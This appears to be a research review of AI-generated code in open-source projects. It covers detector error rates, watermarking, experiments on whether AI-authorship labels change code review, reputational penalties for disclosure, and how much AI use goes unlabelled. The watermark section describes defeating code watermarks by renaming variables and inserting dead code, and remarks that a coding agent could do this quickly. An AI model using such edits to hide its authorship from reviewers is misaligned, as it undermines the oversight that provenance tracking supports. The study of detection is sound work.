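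Published results vary widely. Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code*, took 5,069 Python problems with human solutions and had ChatGPT solve them using 13 variations of the prompt. All five detectors they tested did poorly at telling the human solutions from ChatGPT's. Suh and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code*, also found existing tools unreliable and built their own classifiers, the best of which reached an F1 score of 82.55 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of AI programs caught, but it does not measure how often a classifier flags human-written code as AI-generated, which a project would most need to know.

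Other detectors look at style without training on labelled examples. Many detectors for prose measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since models tend to choose likely words. Code is harder to classify this way because the rules of a programming language make everyone's code predictable. *Between Lines of Code* (Shi et al., 2024) found that models are more regular than people in details such as spacing and blank lines. Its detector inserts random spaces and line breaks and measures how much less predictable the code becomes to a language model. The drop tends to be larger for AI-written code. However, many projects run every change through a formatter, which gives human and AI code the same spacing.

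These studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and their accuracy may not carry over to current ones. Pull requests are also harder to classify than the complete solutions in most test sets. They mix old and new code, people edit what a model wrote, and an agent that has read the surrounding files can copy their style. Many are very short. Levin's patch added seven lines, most of which the kernel's standard hash table requires, so a human version would have looked nearly the same. Its one real flaw was a deletion, which a detector that reads only the new code would miss.

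### Watermarks

A company that runs a model can make its output easier to detect by hiding a statistical pattern in it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) sets out the best-known method. Before the model picks each token, a secret rule based on the preceding token divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone who knows the rule can detect it by counting the green tokens.

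If half the vocabulary is green, unmarked code of *n* tokens should contain about *n*/2 green ones. With *g* green tokens, the detector computes

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

which measures how far the count is above chance. Take a function of 200 tokens, 130 of them green. Then *z* is 30/√50, or about 4.2, and unmarked code would score that high less than once in 50,000 times. In a patch of only 20 tokens with the same proportion, 13 are green and *z* is about 1.3. Unmarked code would do as well 13% of the time, so the result means very little.

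Editing weakens the signal quickly. Suppose someone renames the variables in the 200-token function, and half the tokens no longer follow the pattern. Changing one token can also break the pattern at the next, because each token's green list depends on the token before it. The expected number of green tokens drops from 130 to 115, and *z* drops to 2.1. About one in 50 unmarked functions would reach that score.

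In *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, Suresh and colleagues (2024) edited watermarked Python without changing what the programs did, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. Detection rates fell below 50% in many cases. A coding agent could make such changes in seconds.

Code is also harder to watermark than prose, because the language often permits only one next token, and forcing a green token there could break the program. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee et al., 2023) therefore marks and counts only the tokens where more than one token was plausible. This protects the quality of the code but leaves fewer tokens to count in a short change. Watermarking also doesn't help detect code from models whose providers don't add a watermark, or from open-weight models that users run themselves.

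### How many accusations would be wrong?

Imagine that a project receives 1,000 unlabelled pull requests, of which AI wrote 200. Its detector catches 90% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Human-written | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 flags from the "90% accurate" detector, 80 (31%) are false. The people wrongly flagged followed the rules. If the errors are independent, someone who submits ten pull requests without using AI has a 65% chance of at least one false flag.

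Light editing makes this worse. If contributors try to hide AI use by renaming a few variables, and the detector then catches only 45% of AI code, it raises 90 correct flags and the same 80 false ones, so nearly half of its flags are wrong.

Successful disclosure has a similar effect. Suppose 150 of the 200 AI users start labelling their work. That leaves 50 unlabelled AI-written changes among the same 800 human ones. The original detector correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 80, so 64% of its flags are wrong. A stricter threshold would help, but it would also miss more AI code. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of human code and still caught 90% of AI code, just 8 of its 188 flags in the original pile would be false. A vendor would have to demonstrate that error rate on ordinary pull requests in the project's own language, including edited ones.

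Detectors are better suited to estimating how much AI code there is overall. In the original example, the detector flagged 26% of changes, and the project can correct for its error rates to get the true share, (26% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 20%. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2025) uses a classifier to estimate that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that US contributors added on GitHub in late 2024. Such an estimate can be useful even though the researchers can't be sure about any particular function, but it depends on error rates staying the same as models and editing habits change.

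### What a project can enforce

A project can enforce rules about events that its own systems detect. It can require contributors to log in and sign their commits, block a merge until two people have approved it, and reject a pull request whose disclosure field is empty. It can also automatically label changes from known agent accounts. An employer can also supply a coding agent that keeps its own log and block other agents on company computers. A volunteer project has no such control over its contributors' computers.

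Disclosure depends mostly on contributors' honesty, as kernel developers complained when they debated a mandatory tag. Contributors who are willing to comply still learn from the rule what the project expects, and a maintainer can act when someone admits to breaking it or leaves a chatbot's reply in a code comment. A detector's flag could justify asking the contributor a question, but at the error rates above it is poor grounds for rejecting the change or banning the person.

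Developers searching the history and reviewers checking a change before it is merged should therefore read a missing label as "not stated" rather than "human". If reviewers examine labelled changes more closely than unlabelled ones, a contributor who wants an easy review has a reason to leave the label out.

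## Does an AI label change what reviewers check and accept?

Three controlled experiments are relevant to Rostedt's claim that he would have found the mistake in Levin's patch if he had known an LLM wrote it, but their results differ. In one, students accepted slightly fewer patches when they thought a machine had written them. In another, students fixed more bugs when they knew Copilot had written the code. In the third, a much larger experiment with 385 participants, the label had no detectable effect on whether people accepted wrong code. None measured whether a label helps professional reviewers find defects in a realistic change, so the most important step in the argument, that a label lets reviewers correct for their mistaken trust, is still unproven.

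### Accepting patches from a machine

The oldest experiment predates modern language models. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (2020), Huang, Leach and colleagues asked 37 computer science students to judge 60 pull requests while lying in a brain scanner with a built-in eye tracker. Before each pull request, the students saw a picture of its supposed author for five seconds. The picture showed a man, a woman or a computer, which stood for a program that repairs bugs automatically. They then had 25 seconds to read the change and accept or reject it. The changes came from real C and C++ projects and averaged fewer than three changed lines.

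In fact, people had written all 60 pull requests. The researchers assigned the pictures at random, 20 of each kind, and gave a second group of students the same pull requests with different pictures, so differences in how students treated the same pull request should reflect the label and not the code. The students didn't know the experiment was about authorship.

Reviewers accepted 78.0% of the pull requests with a machine label, 79.7% of those with a man's picture and 84.4% of those with a woman's. If the labels made no difference, chance would produce a spread this wide only about 2% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers are biased against machines. They report a gap of 4%, which matches the difference between the acceptance rate for the machine label and the average rate for the two human ones.

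However, most of that gap comes from the high acceptance rate for women. Pull requests with the machine label were accepted only 1.7 percentage points less often than those with the man's picture. If each label accounted for a third of the 1,722 decisions, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that students favoured pull requests with women's pictures than that they marked down the machine's.

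There is also no sign that the machine label made students check more carefully. They spent 21.7 seconds on a pull request whether the picture showed a machine or a man, though a 25-second limit left little time for extra care. The eye tracker produced usable data for 24 students, and their overall looking patterns did not differ significantly between labels. The brain scans don't help here, because the researchers used them to compare how men and women respond to code by men and women.

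The students were more negative about machines in their own accounts than in their decisions. In a questionnaire afterwards, they made 23 comments that the machine's changes were worse and 8 that they were better, although no machine had written any of the changes. Yet only four of the 37 students said they would consider whether a person or a machine had written a change. Opinions about AI code are therefore a poor guide to how a reviewer will treat a particular patch. The same caution applies to surveys about current tools, such as *Plausible Is Not Enough*, in which 61% of respondents said they require more evidence before approving AI-authored changes.

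A smaller experiment from the same year suggests that a label might change where people look. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) gave ten students up to ten minutes for each of six patches to a Java charting library, and let them browse the whole project. The named author, again chosen at random, was either a repair program or an invented person. Acceptance, accuracy and time did not differ significantly between the two labels. But the students looked more at the patched code when they thought a person had written the patch, and more at the tests, which check whether the code works, when they thought a machine had.

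Ten students is a small sample, and one of the statistics looks wrong. Bertram and colleagues report F(1, 5) = 2.149 for the overall shift in attention and call it significant at the 5% level, but those numbers give a p-value of about 0.2. Even if the shift is real, it may not be an improvement. Levin's patch removed a marking that affects speed but not results, so ordinary tests would have passed. A reviewer who responded to an AI label by studying the tests would have been less likely to notice the deletion.

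### Repairing Copilot's code

The best evidence in favour of labels comes from people who were fixing code. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people at a university, most of them students, to check and repair three small Java programs: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management system. Copilot had written the code, and the researchers had chosen prompts that led it to make 12 typical mistakes in all. Participants had 20 minutes per program and could run the code, use a debugger and ask Copilot for help.

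The researchers told 14 participants, chosen at random, that Copilot had written the code, and told the other 14 nothing about its origin. Eleven of those 14 said afterwards that they hadn't realised an LLM wrote it. Both groups worked on identical code, with these results:

| Measure | Told | Not told | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Self-reported effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |
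| Total time with eyes resting on text | 254 s | 207 s | 0.050 |
| Time spent reading the task instructions | 48.6 | 67.4 | 0.029 |
| Searches and jumps through the code | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Time spent moving the eyes between places | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.076 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the information had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

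People in the informed group fixed, on average, about 1.5 more of the 12 bugs. The group did better on eight bugs, the same on three and worse on one. They also seem to have worked harder. They reported more effort, spent more time looking at the text and perhaps searched more.

With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. If the p-value for bugs fixed comes from comparing two groups of 14, the data are consistent with a true benefit of anywhere from less than one percentage point to about 26. The evidence on searching, eye movements and use of Copilot is weaker. Tang and colleagues call results with a p-value below 0.10 "partially" significant, a threshold that one in ten comparisons would pass by chance. They compared the groups on eight kinds of editor activity, as well as on reading, eye movements and workload.

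Informed participants spent less time on the prompts, which appeared as comments in the code, relative to the code itself. Their ratio of time on code to time on comments was 0.233, against 0.179 for the other group. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that informed participants concentrated more on the prompts, so the experiment doesn't establish where the label directed people's attention.

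The interviews suggest that knowing a model wrote a strange line could help a reviewer consider that there may be no reason for it. In the path-finding puzzle, Copilot had hard-coded the example's expected answers. The numbers confused one participant, who "thought there would be some special meanings". Rostedt made a similar assumption when he trusted Levin not to remove a marking without mentioning it.

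The same interviews suggest a risk that labels could lead some reviewers to check less. One participant expected to be more careful with code known to come from an LLM, but another expected less work. They would check only the logic and trust the repetitive parts, believing that a model gets these either all right or all wrong. That could save time if the belief is correct, but otherwise the reviewer would miss a mistake in the eighth of ten similar lines. The belief also came from experience with an early version of Copilot, and newer models may fail in other places.

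This experiment was very different from code review. The participants had instructions to find and fix bugs, so the label only had to help them work out what had gone wrong. A reviewer has to decide whether anything is wrong, usually without running the code for 20 minutes. Rostedt, for example, was not looking for a bug in Levin's patch, which worked.

### Accepting a wrong revision

In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a reviewer's actual decision. On GitHub and similar platforms, people taking part in a review can suggest replacement code for particular lines, and others can accept the suggestion with one click. The researchers asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and decide whether to accept one such suggestion. Some participants saw low-complexity code and others saw high-complexity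 code. The suggestion was labeled as human or AI, and it was either correct or incorrect.

Because the researchers knew which revisions were correct, they could separate good decisions from bad ones. They counted accepting an incorrect revision as over-compliance and rejecting a correct one as under-compliance. Accepting a correct revision or rejecting an incorrect one counted as appropriate compliance.

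This is a big advantage over measuring acceptance alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose reviewers judge 50 correct and 50 faulty changes:

| | Correct changes accepted | Faulty changes accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Label makes reviewers suspicious of everything | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Label helps reviewers recognise faults | 45 | 15 | 60 |

Acceptance falls from 70 to 60 in both labelled cases. But the suspicious reviewers reject five more faulty changes and five more good ones, while the better-informed reviewers reject ten more faulty changes and no additional good ones. Huang and colleagues measured only acceptance, the equivalent of the last column, so even a clear drop would not have shown that the students had become better reviewers.

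An AI label could also increase over-compliance. Spinellis's *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* points to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and check their output too little. People with this bias accept more of a system's incorrect suggestions and notice fewer of the problems the system missed. A reviewer who thinks models are better programmers than most colleagues might take the label "suggested by AI" as a reason to trust the code.

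Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported effect of the label in either direction. Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The researchers found no statistically supported evidence for their suspicion that people might rely more on the label as a shortcut when reviewing complex code.

For a project that wants fewer wrong approvals, this evidence supports keeping changes simple more than it supports labelling them. But it concerns a single revision offered during a review, not a whole pull request. A reviewer told that AI wrote 400 new lines has more decisions to make about what to read closely, so they have more opportunities to use the label.

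### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. *Plausible Is Not Enough* similarly describes the evidence on labels as mixed, with results that depend on the task and the outcome measured.

The effect of a label probably depends on the task. Participants in the repair experiment had time to act on what they knew, by searching the code, running it and trying another approach. Students with 25 seconds, or people deciding on one proposed revision, could do much less with the same information. If a label works by prompting extra checking, it should have more effect where people have the time and tools to check.

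The studies also differed in the machine's role. Huang and colleagues presented a program that had produced the patch by itself, so no person had vouched for the code. A tag such as "Assisted-by", however, appears next to the sign-off of someone who takes responsibility for the change. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Microsoft in which an AI label made no detectable difference, even to the number of comments reviewers left. The researchers suggest human responsibility for the code as one possible reason. If they are right, the findings on autonomous programs apply better to pull requests from a coding agent's own account than to a person's disclosed use of AI.

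People's beliefs about the machine must also have changed. Few students in 2020 can have had much experience with automatic repair programs, and 20 of the 28 participants in the Copilot experiment had never used Copilot. People learn from a label only what kind of author was involved, and what they infer from that depends on what they already know about such authors. Developers who use AI every day may have a more accurate idea of its mistakes, which would make the label more useful to them. But they may also assume that AI had a part in most code, in which case they would learn almost nothing from the label. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because none of them compared people with different expectations while keeping everything else the same.

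Finally, acceptance, wrong acceptance and bugs fixed can change independently. A label could help reviewers fix a bug they have already found without helping them find it, and it could make them accept less code without making them better at judging it.

### How large an effect could a null result hide?

The largest experiment found "no statistically supported effect" of labels, but that doesn't show that labels do nothing. The data are compatible with no effect and may also be compatible with a useful one.

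A study can measure no effect even when the label has a real one. Suppose half of 385 participants saw an incorrect revision, and half of those saw it with an AI label, so that each group had about 96 people. If 40% of each group accepted the revision, the measured effect of the label would be zero. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from 14 percentage points fewer wrong acceptances to 14 points more. A label that cut wrong acceptances from 40% to 30% would be useful, yet an experiment with groups of this size would fail to detect that effect about seven times in ten. An analysis that combines all the decisions can give a more precise estimate, depending on its assumptions.

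The experiment detected an effect of complexity on over-compliance, so it would probably also have detected a label effect of similar size. The label is therefore unlikely to matter much more than complexity in this task, but it could still have a modest effect.

An average can also hide opposite effects. If the AI label makes sceptical reviewers reject more and enthusiastic ones accept more, the overall acceptance rate may not change, but a project with mostly sceptical reviewers would see more rejections. The label can also only influence reviewers who notice it, and they may miss a single sentence or line among many.

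Even so, Rostedt's claim implies a large effect on at least some reviewers. None of these experiments found an effect that large in code review, so those who want labels for this purpose need to show that they help.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would need professional reviewers, realistic changes with planted defects, a randomly assigned label, and a record of both reading time and defects found. Researchers already have the methods. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an automatically generated review, and the researchers measured the issues found, the time spent and the reviewers' confidence. The experiment did not vary what reviewers knew about the code's author. Butler and colleagues randomised an AI label on code with planted bugs, but they report ratings and numbers of comments,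 which don't measure whether reviewers found the bugs. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still called for controlled and field studies of automation bias among reviewers, and for research on whether provenance records improve review.

The changes should resemble ordinary pull requests, with a description, tests and enough surrounding code to understand them. For Ana's late-fee function, one version might be correct, another might start charging a day too early, and a third might quietly delete an older check that stops customers from paying the same fee twice. The deletion would test whether a label helps reviewers catch the kind of flaw that Levin's patch contained. Without the correct version, the researchers could not tell careful reviewers from those who object to everything.

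They should also count a defect as found only if the reviewer identifies it. A reviewer who rejects the third version because the function is too long has made the right decision by luck, and the author will probably shorten the function and resubmit it with the check still missing.

An experiment would be more informative if it included both human-written and AI-written changes and showed each with and without the AI label. This requires some deception, as in the experiment with pull requests in a scanner, but it would show why a label works. If the label helps reviewers find mistakes only in code that a model wrote, they are probably using their knowledge of models' typical mistakes. If it helps equally with human-written code, they are probably just reading more carefully, and a project could get the same benefit by asking them to do that.

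Detection rates alone can't show whether a label is worthwhile, because extra care takes time. Suppose every change contains one defect, and reviewers without a label spend 20 minutes on each change and find 40% of the defects. With a label, they spend 30 minutes and find 50%, so they find one defect an hour instead of 1.2. That may be worthwhile for code that handles payments, but not for a project with a long queue of unreviewed changes.

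Reviewers might also take the extra time they spend on labelled changes from unlabelled ones. Researchers could test this by giving some reviewers a mixture of labelled and unlabelled changes and giving others the same changes with no labels. If the first group finds fewer defects in its *unlabelled* changes than the second group finds in the same changes, the labels have drawn attention away from them. This would be especially harmful where contributors leave the label off, because reviewers would then give the least attention to undisclosed AI code.

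Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of finding a rise in the detection rate from 40% to 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 reviews of faulty changes with the label and as many without it, assuming the reviews are independent. For a rise to 45%, they would need about 1,500 of each. Professional reviewers are expensive, which may be why the experiments so far have used students, short tasks or both.

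The experiment would also have to last longer than an afternoon. People who know they are in an experiment tend to expect planted bugs, so they may read everything more closely than they would at work. They may also pay more attention to a label when it is new than they would after a few weeks. The share of changes that are labelled matters too, because a reviewer can spend an extra ten minutes on each of two labelled changes out of 20, but probably not on each of 18. A company could study this by randomly showing or hiding accurate labels in its own review tool for several months, then comparing the defects that reviewers caught with those that surfaced after release. It would not need to plant bugs, but it would have to wait for missed defects to surface.

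## Does disclosure hurt the author's standing, and do authors hide AI use?

Authors may leave out an AI label to get an easier review, or to protect their reputation if reviewers think less of people who disclose AI use. An experiment at one technology company found such a penalty, but a later one at another company did not. A lot of AI-assisted code goes unlabelled, often for reasons that have little to do with reputation.

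When authors don't disclose all their AI use, some AI-assisted code passes for human code. Suppose AI helped with 60 of 100 changes, and the authors disclosed this for 15 of them. Of the 85 unlabelled changes, 45 (53%) also involved AI, so a reviewer who assumes that unlabelled code is human would be wrong more often than right. Missing labels also make the difference in defect rates between AI-assisted and human code look smaller. If 12% of AI-assisted changes and 8% of human ones contain a defect, about 10% of the unlabelled changes will contain one. Comparing labelled with unlabelled changes would then show a gap of about two percentage points instead of the true four.

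### What disclosure costs the author

The broadest evidence of a penalty comes from outside programming. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 preregistered experiments with more than 5,000 people. In every experiment, participants put less trust in people who disclosed using AI. Ober (2025) gives some of the figures in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*: students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with the grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying AI had only proofread the text, did not prevent the drop.

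Schilke and Reimann say the loss occurs because people expect writing and thinking to take human effort, so work done with AI seems less legitimate. Code reviewers may react differently, because they can judge the code's quality by reading it rather than taking it on trust.

The experiments also showed that people lose more trust if someone else exposes their AI use than if they disclose it themselves. Whether hiding it preserves more trust therefore depends on the chance of exposure. If people lose twice as much trust from exposure as from disclosure, they lose less on average by hiding their AI use whenever that chance is below 50%. Schilke and Reimann suggest in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that strict enforcement with AI detectors could motivate people to comply. But detectors make errors on code, so such enforcement would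 also wrongly accuse people who had not used AI.

*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) describes an experiment in which Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu asked 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company to review identical Python code. The researchers told them that a man or a woman had written it, with or without AI. On an 11-point scale, the engineers rated the author's competence at an average of 6.80 when told the author had not used AI and 6.18 when told the author had, a drop of 9%.

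Researchers compare this drop with other studies using Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation (how widely individual ratings vary). Here *d* was −0.31. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 62% of the ratings given to authors without AI were above the average for authors with AI, compared with 50% if there were no penalty.

The penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted the company's AI assistant. Butler and colleagues give the effect as −0.46 among these reviewers and −0.02 among adopters. The penalty was also larger for women, whose ratings fell by 0.83 points. Men's ratings fell by 0.41, although Gai told HR Reporter in *‘Competence penalty’* that a man's rating "remains the same" when he uses AI.

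The researchers also asked 919 engineers whether their manager would think less of their coding ability for using AI. Among those who expected a large penalty, 33% had used the assistant, compared with 61% of those who expected almost none. Most expected little penalty, since average agreement was below 2 on a seven-point scale for both men and women. Gai told HR Reporter that compulsory disclosure could lead people either to avoid AI or to lie about using it, but the study measured only whether people used AI, not whether they hid it.

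Authors also want their changes merged, and the evidence on whether AI use hurts their chances is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compared merge rates for contributors with different levels of code ownership in a project. Among those in the top half by ownership, 89.7% of human-only pull requests were merged, compared with 73.2% of those written with AI. Among contributors who owned none of the code, pull requests written with AI did better, with 84.8% merged compared with 78.4% of human-only ones. AI use was not randomly assigned, so the gaps may reflect the kinds of work people gave to AI. Some of the "human-only" changes may also have involved undisclosed AI.

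### No detectable penalty at Microsoft

For their experiment in October and November 2025, Butler and colleagues asked 447 engineers at Microsoft, where AI use was already normal, to review the same four pieces of code, which produced 1,788 reviews. Each piece had a fictional author, either a "Level 1 Engineer" or a "Principal Engineer", and its commit message ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". Every participant saw all four combinations of author level and AI statement, matched to the code at random.

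Participants rated the author's coding ability and how competent, skilful and masterful the author seemed. The researchers combined these ratings into a competence score, in which one unit is roughly one standard deviation. The AI label changed the score by −0.034, with a 95% interval of −0.130 to 0.061. This is consistent with a small penalty, no effect or a small benefit, but it rules out a penalty as large as the one in China, which would be about −0.28 on this scale.

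The senior title raised the competence score by 0.178, about five times the size of the AI estimate. Reviewers also rated the code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a principal engineer had written it. In the student experiment by Yabesi and colleagues, by contrast, seniority made no clear difference to decisions. The effect of the title also makes the AI result harder to dismiss, because it shows that these reviewers were clearly not judging the code alone.

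In the researchers' model, −0.034 is the effect for junior authors only, but they found no sign that the effect differed for senior authors. They did not preregister the study.

The result has other limits. All the participants worked for one American company, and they rated their comfort with disclosing AI-generated code at about 6 out of 7. The label was an ordinary sentence in the commit message, and the researchers did not check whether each participant had noticed it. Anyone who missed it would have pulled the measured effect toward zero. Some did notice it, because 28 of the 238 written comments on AI-labelled reviews mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the others. When asked for the author's level, participants gave the title shown on the screen only 48.1% of the time, though some may have given their own opinion of the author's skill instead.

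The experiment compared disclosure with an explicit denial of AI use, but few real commits contain such a denial. Authors who don't disclose AI use usually say nothing about it. The researchers also kept the authors' gender ambiguous, so they could not test whether women face a larger penalty.

### Who declares AI use, and why

Some developers disclose AI use in the code itself. Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025), in *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, collected 613 GitHub files with comments such as "Note: AI-generated function". Unlike many of the other records, such comments stay with the code through squashing and reformatting, but they can become outdated when someone rewrites the code below them.

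About 69% of the comments covered part of a file, such as a function, and the rest covered the whole file. About a third only acknowledged the AI, usually by name. Others explained the code, gave the date, or linked to the chatbot conversation. One in ten warned of possible faults, as in "I wrote this with Github Copilot, don't trust it". Such a warning gives a reviewer much more to act on than an acknowledgment alone.

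Kashif and colleagues then surveyed 111 developers who used AI-generated code. Of these, 13.5% always declared it, 63.1% sometimes did and 23.4% never did. Their reasons for declaring it included keeping track of the code for later review and debugging (43 people) and transparency, accountability or ethics (23 people). Of those who gave reasons for not declaring it, 13 said they had checked and changed the code so much that it had become their own, and another 13 thought a declaration was unnecessary, including one who compared it to declaring a spell-checker.

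Fear for their reputation was not among the main reasons people gave for not declaring AI use, although they may be reluctant to admit to it. The researchers recruited some participants from the repositories where they had found the comments, so the sample probably includes too many people who declare AI use.

Developers who sometimes declare AI code tend to do so when they have used a lot of it and changed little. If most developers did this, labels would mark the code that people had worked on least, which is what a reviewer would want to know. But this relies on developers to judge their own checking, and they may overrate it. Developers surveyed for *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) worried more about other people's AI-generated code (an average score of 3.9) than about their own (3.1).

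Interviews show that some people deliberately hide their AI use. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), office workers describe concealing it because colleagues might judge them. A software engineer in the same study gave a different reason for not mentioning it, saying that nobody consults a colleague about every line they type. Computing students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) overwhelmingly hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, for example by switching tabs or dimming their screens. Students may also worry about breaking course rules, so their behavior is weak evidence of what professional developers do.

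Even when a contribution says that AI helped, the disclosure may not have been the author's decision. In *Developers and Generative AI*, Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in January 2025 for commits, issues and pull requests that acknowledged help from ChatGPT or Copilot. After filtering, 93% of the 32,651 Copilot candidates followed standard templates. Most of these were pull requests in which Copilot had written the description and added a line saying so. Tufano and colleagues warn that the remaining cases show only the uses that developers were willing to disclose, which may be the ones they considered acceptable.

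### How much AI use goes unlabelled?

Nobody can count the changes whose authors used AI and left no trace, but two studies have looked for traces that a dataset missed. The dataset, AIDev, is a widely used collection of pull requests, sorted into those by coding agents and those by people. *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5% of the pull requests labeled human disclosed AI help in their own text. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) checked a sample of 200 and found signs of AI authorship in 11, or 5.5% (95% interval 2.8% to 8.9%). These figures give a lower bound on the amount of AI work in the "human" group. They don't measure concealment, because these authors or their tools had left evidence that the dataset overlooked.

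*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,779 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value AI output. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in 13.9% of them and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. In the other 84.5%, they never disclosed it.

That last figure can't be read as the overall rate of hidden AI use, because maintainers had picked out work they considered bad, which leaves out good AI-assisted changes, and two projects supplied about 42% of the cases. Some of the flagged changes may also have been written by humans. Authors protested in only 4.1% of cases, but people whose pull requests were wrongly called slop may have left without objecting.

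Individual accusations of AI use can be impossible to settle. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits carried no agent's signature, so the record does not show who was right.

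Projects that ask contributors to disclose AI use seem to get few disclosures. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined eight mainstream scientific Python projects whose pull request forms all ask about AI. In the median project, contributors disclosed AI use in 4.56% of the pull requests from 2026. In the median of 11 quantum-computing projects, only three of which ask, the figure was 0.43%. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote about 30% of US contributors' new Python functions in late 2024. Functions and pull requests are different units, but unless the eight projects attract unusually few AI users, most AI use there goes undisclosed. A few people can also account for most of the disclosures. In one project, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

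Much AI use goes undisclosed because the tools often don't label commits. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found settings files for Copilot in 92,276 projects by December 2024, but traces of it in fewer than 0.5% of commits. They found settings files for Cursor in 28,909 projects, but no commits that identified it. A developer who used either tool normally, without thinking about disclosure, would leave no label.

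Some projects forbid AI labels. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files that projects write for agents. Among those with rules for commit messages, 7.4% forbid crediting the AI and 3.5% require it. For pull request descriptions, 1.9% forbid disclosure and 5.7% require it. A commit that doesn't credit the AI may therefore reflect the project's rules rather than the contributor's choice.

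Removing the social penalty for disclosure would help only with authors who hide AI use because they fear that penalty. Authors who see nothing worth declaring need a clear rule about what counts, and tools that don't disclose AI use need different default settings.

### If the penalty fades, does the extra care fade too?

The results from the two companies fit together if the penalty depends on whether the reviewer uses AI. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used it to generate code at least occasionally. Applying the Chinese figures to that mix gives

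0.978 × (−0.02) + 0.022 × (−0.46) ≈ −0.03

which is close to what Butler and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, given the width of their interval, but it suggests that the penalty shrinks as more reviewers use AI.

Schilke and Reimann's results are less encouraging, because trust fell even among people who used AI often, and a favourable view of technology reduced the drop only slightly. In the Chinese comparison, the adopters had chosen to use the assistant, so they may have been more tolerant of AI from the start. If so, getting reluctant reviewers to use it might not change their opinion of others who do. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers as their workplace changed.

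The penalty will probably last longer in volunteer projects than at a company like Microsoft. Some maintainers object to AI code on principle, and they often review work from strangers they know little about beyond what is in the pull request.

It matters more whether reviewers can check the code with extra care without judging its author. The Chinese experiment found almost the opposite. AI use lowered the author's competence rating, but the average ratings of the work, 7.02 and 6.90, differed by no more than chance would explain, so there was no sign that reviewers had become more critical of the code.

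At Microsoft, the AI label changed neither the ratings nor the number of comments. A label that doesn't lower ratings may also not make reviewers more careful, but the number of comments is a crude measure of care. The seniority label didn't affect it either, although it clearly affected what reviewers thought. Participants also had to leave at least one comment in 45% of the reviews, and someone can read a change twice and still write only one comment.

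In the Copilot repair experiment by Tang and colleagues, people who knew that Copilot had written the code reported more effort and fixed more bugs, and no human author's reputation was at stake. Extra care therefore doesn't seem to require a lower opinion of a colleague, at least when people are told to look for bugs.

Gai advises employers to remove the AI label or make it desirable. Removing it from the review page would protect authors, and developers could still find AI code later if the project kept the record in its history. But reviewers would lose whatever help the label gives them.

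An AI-use label could still be informative to reviewers at Microsoft, because only 55% of participants said they used AI often or always when generating code. If AI helped with nearly every change, a note that no AI was used would be more informative than the label.

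## How much human review do AI-written changes get in practice?

In the most useful comparison so far, people commented on about 30% of coding agents' pull requests and about the same share of human-written ones in the same repositories. But more of the comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, and people left less feedback of other kinds. These findings come from GitHub's records, which cover far more reviews than the experiments on labels do. However, the records contain only what people typed or clicked, and they can't show whether an AI label caused a difference.

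### What "no review" means

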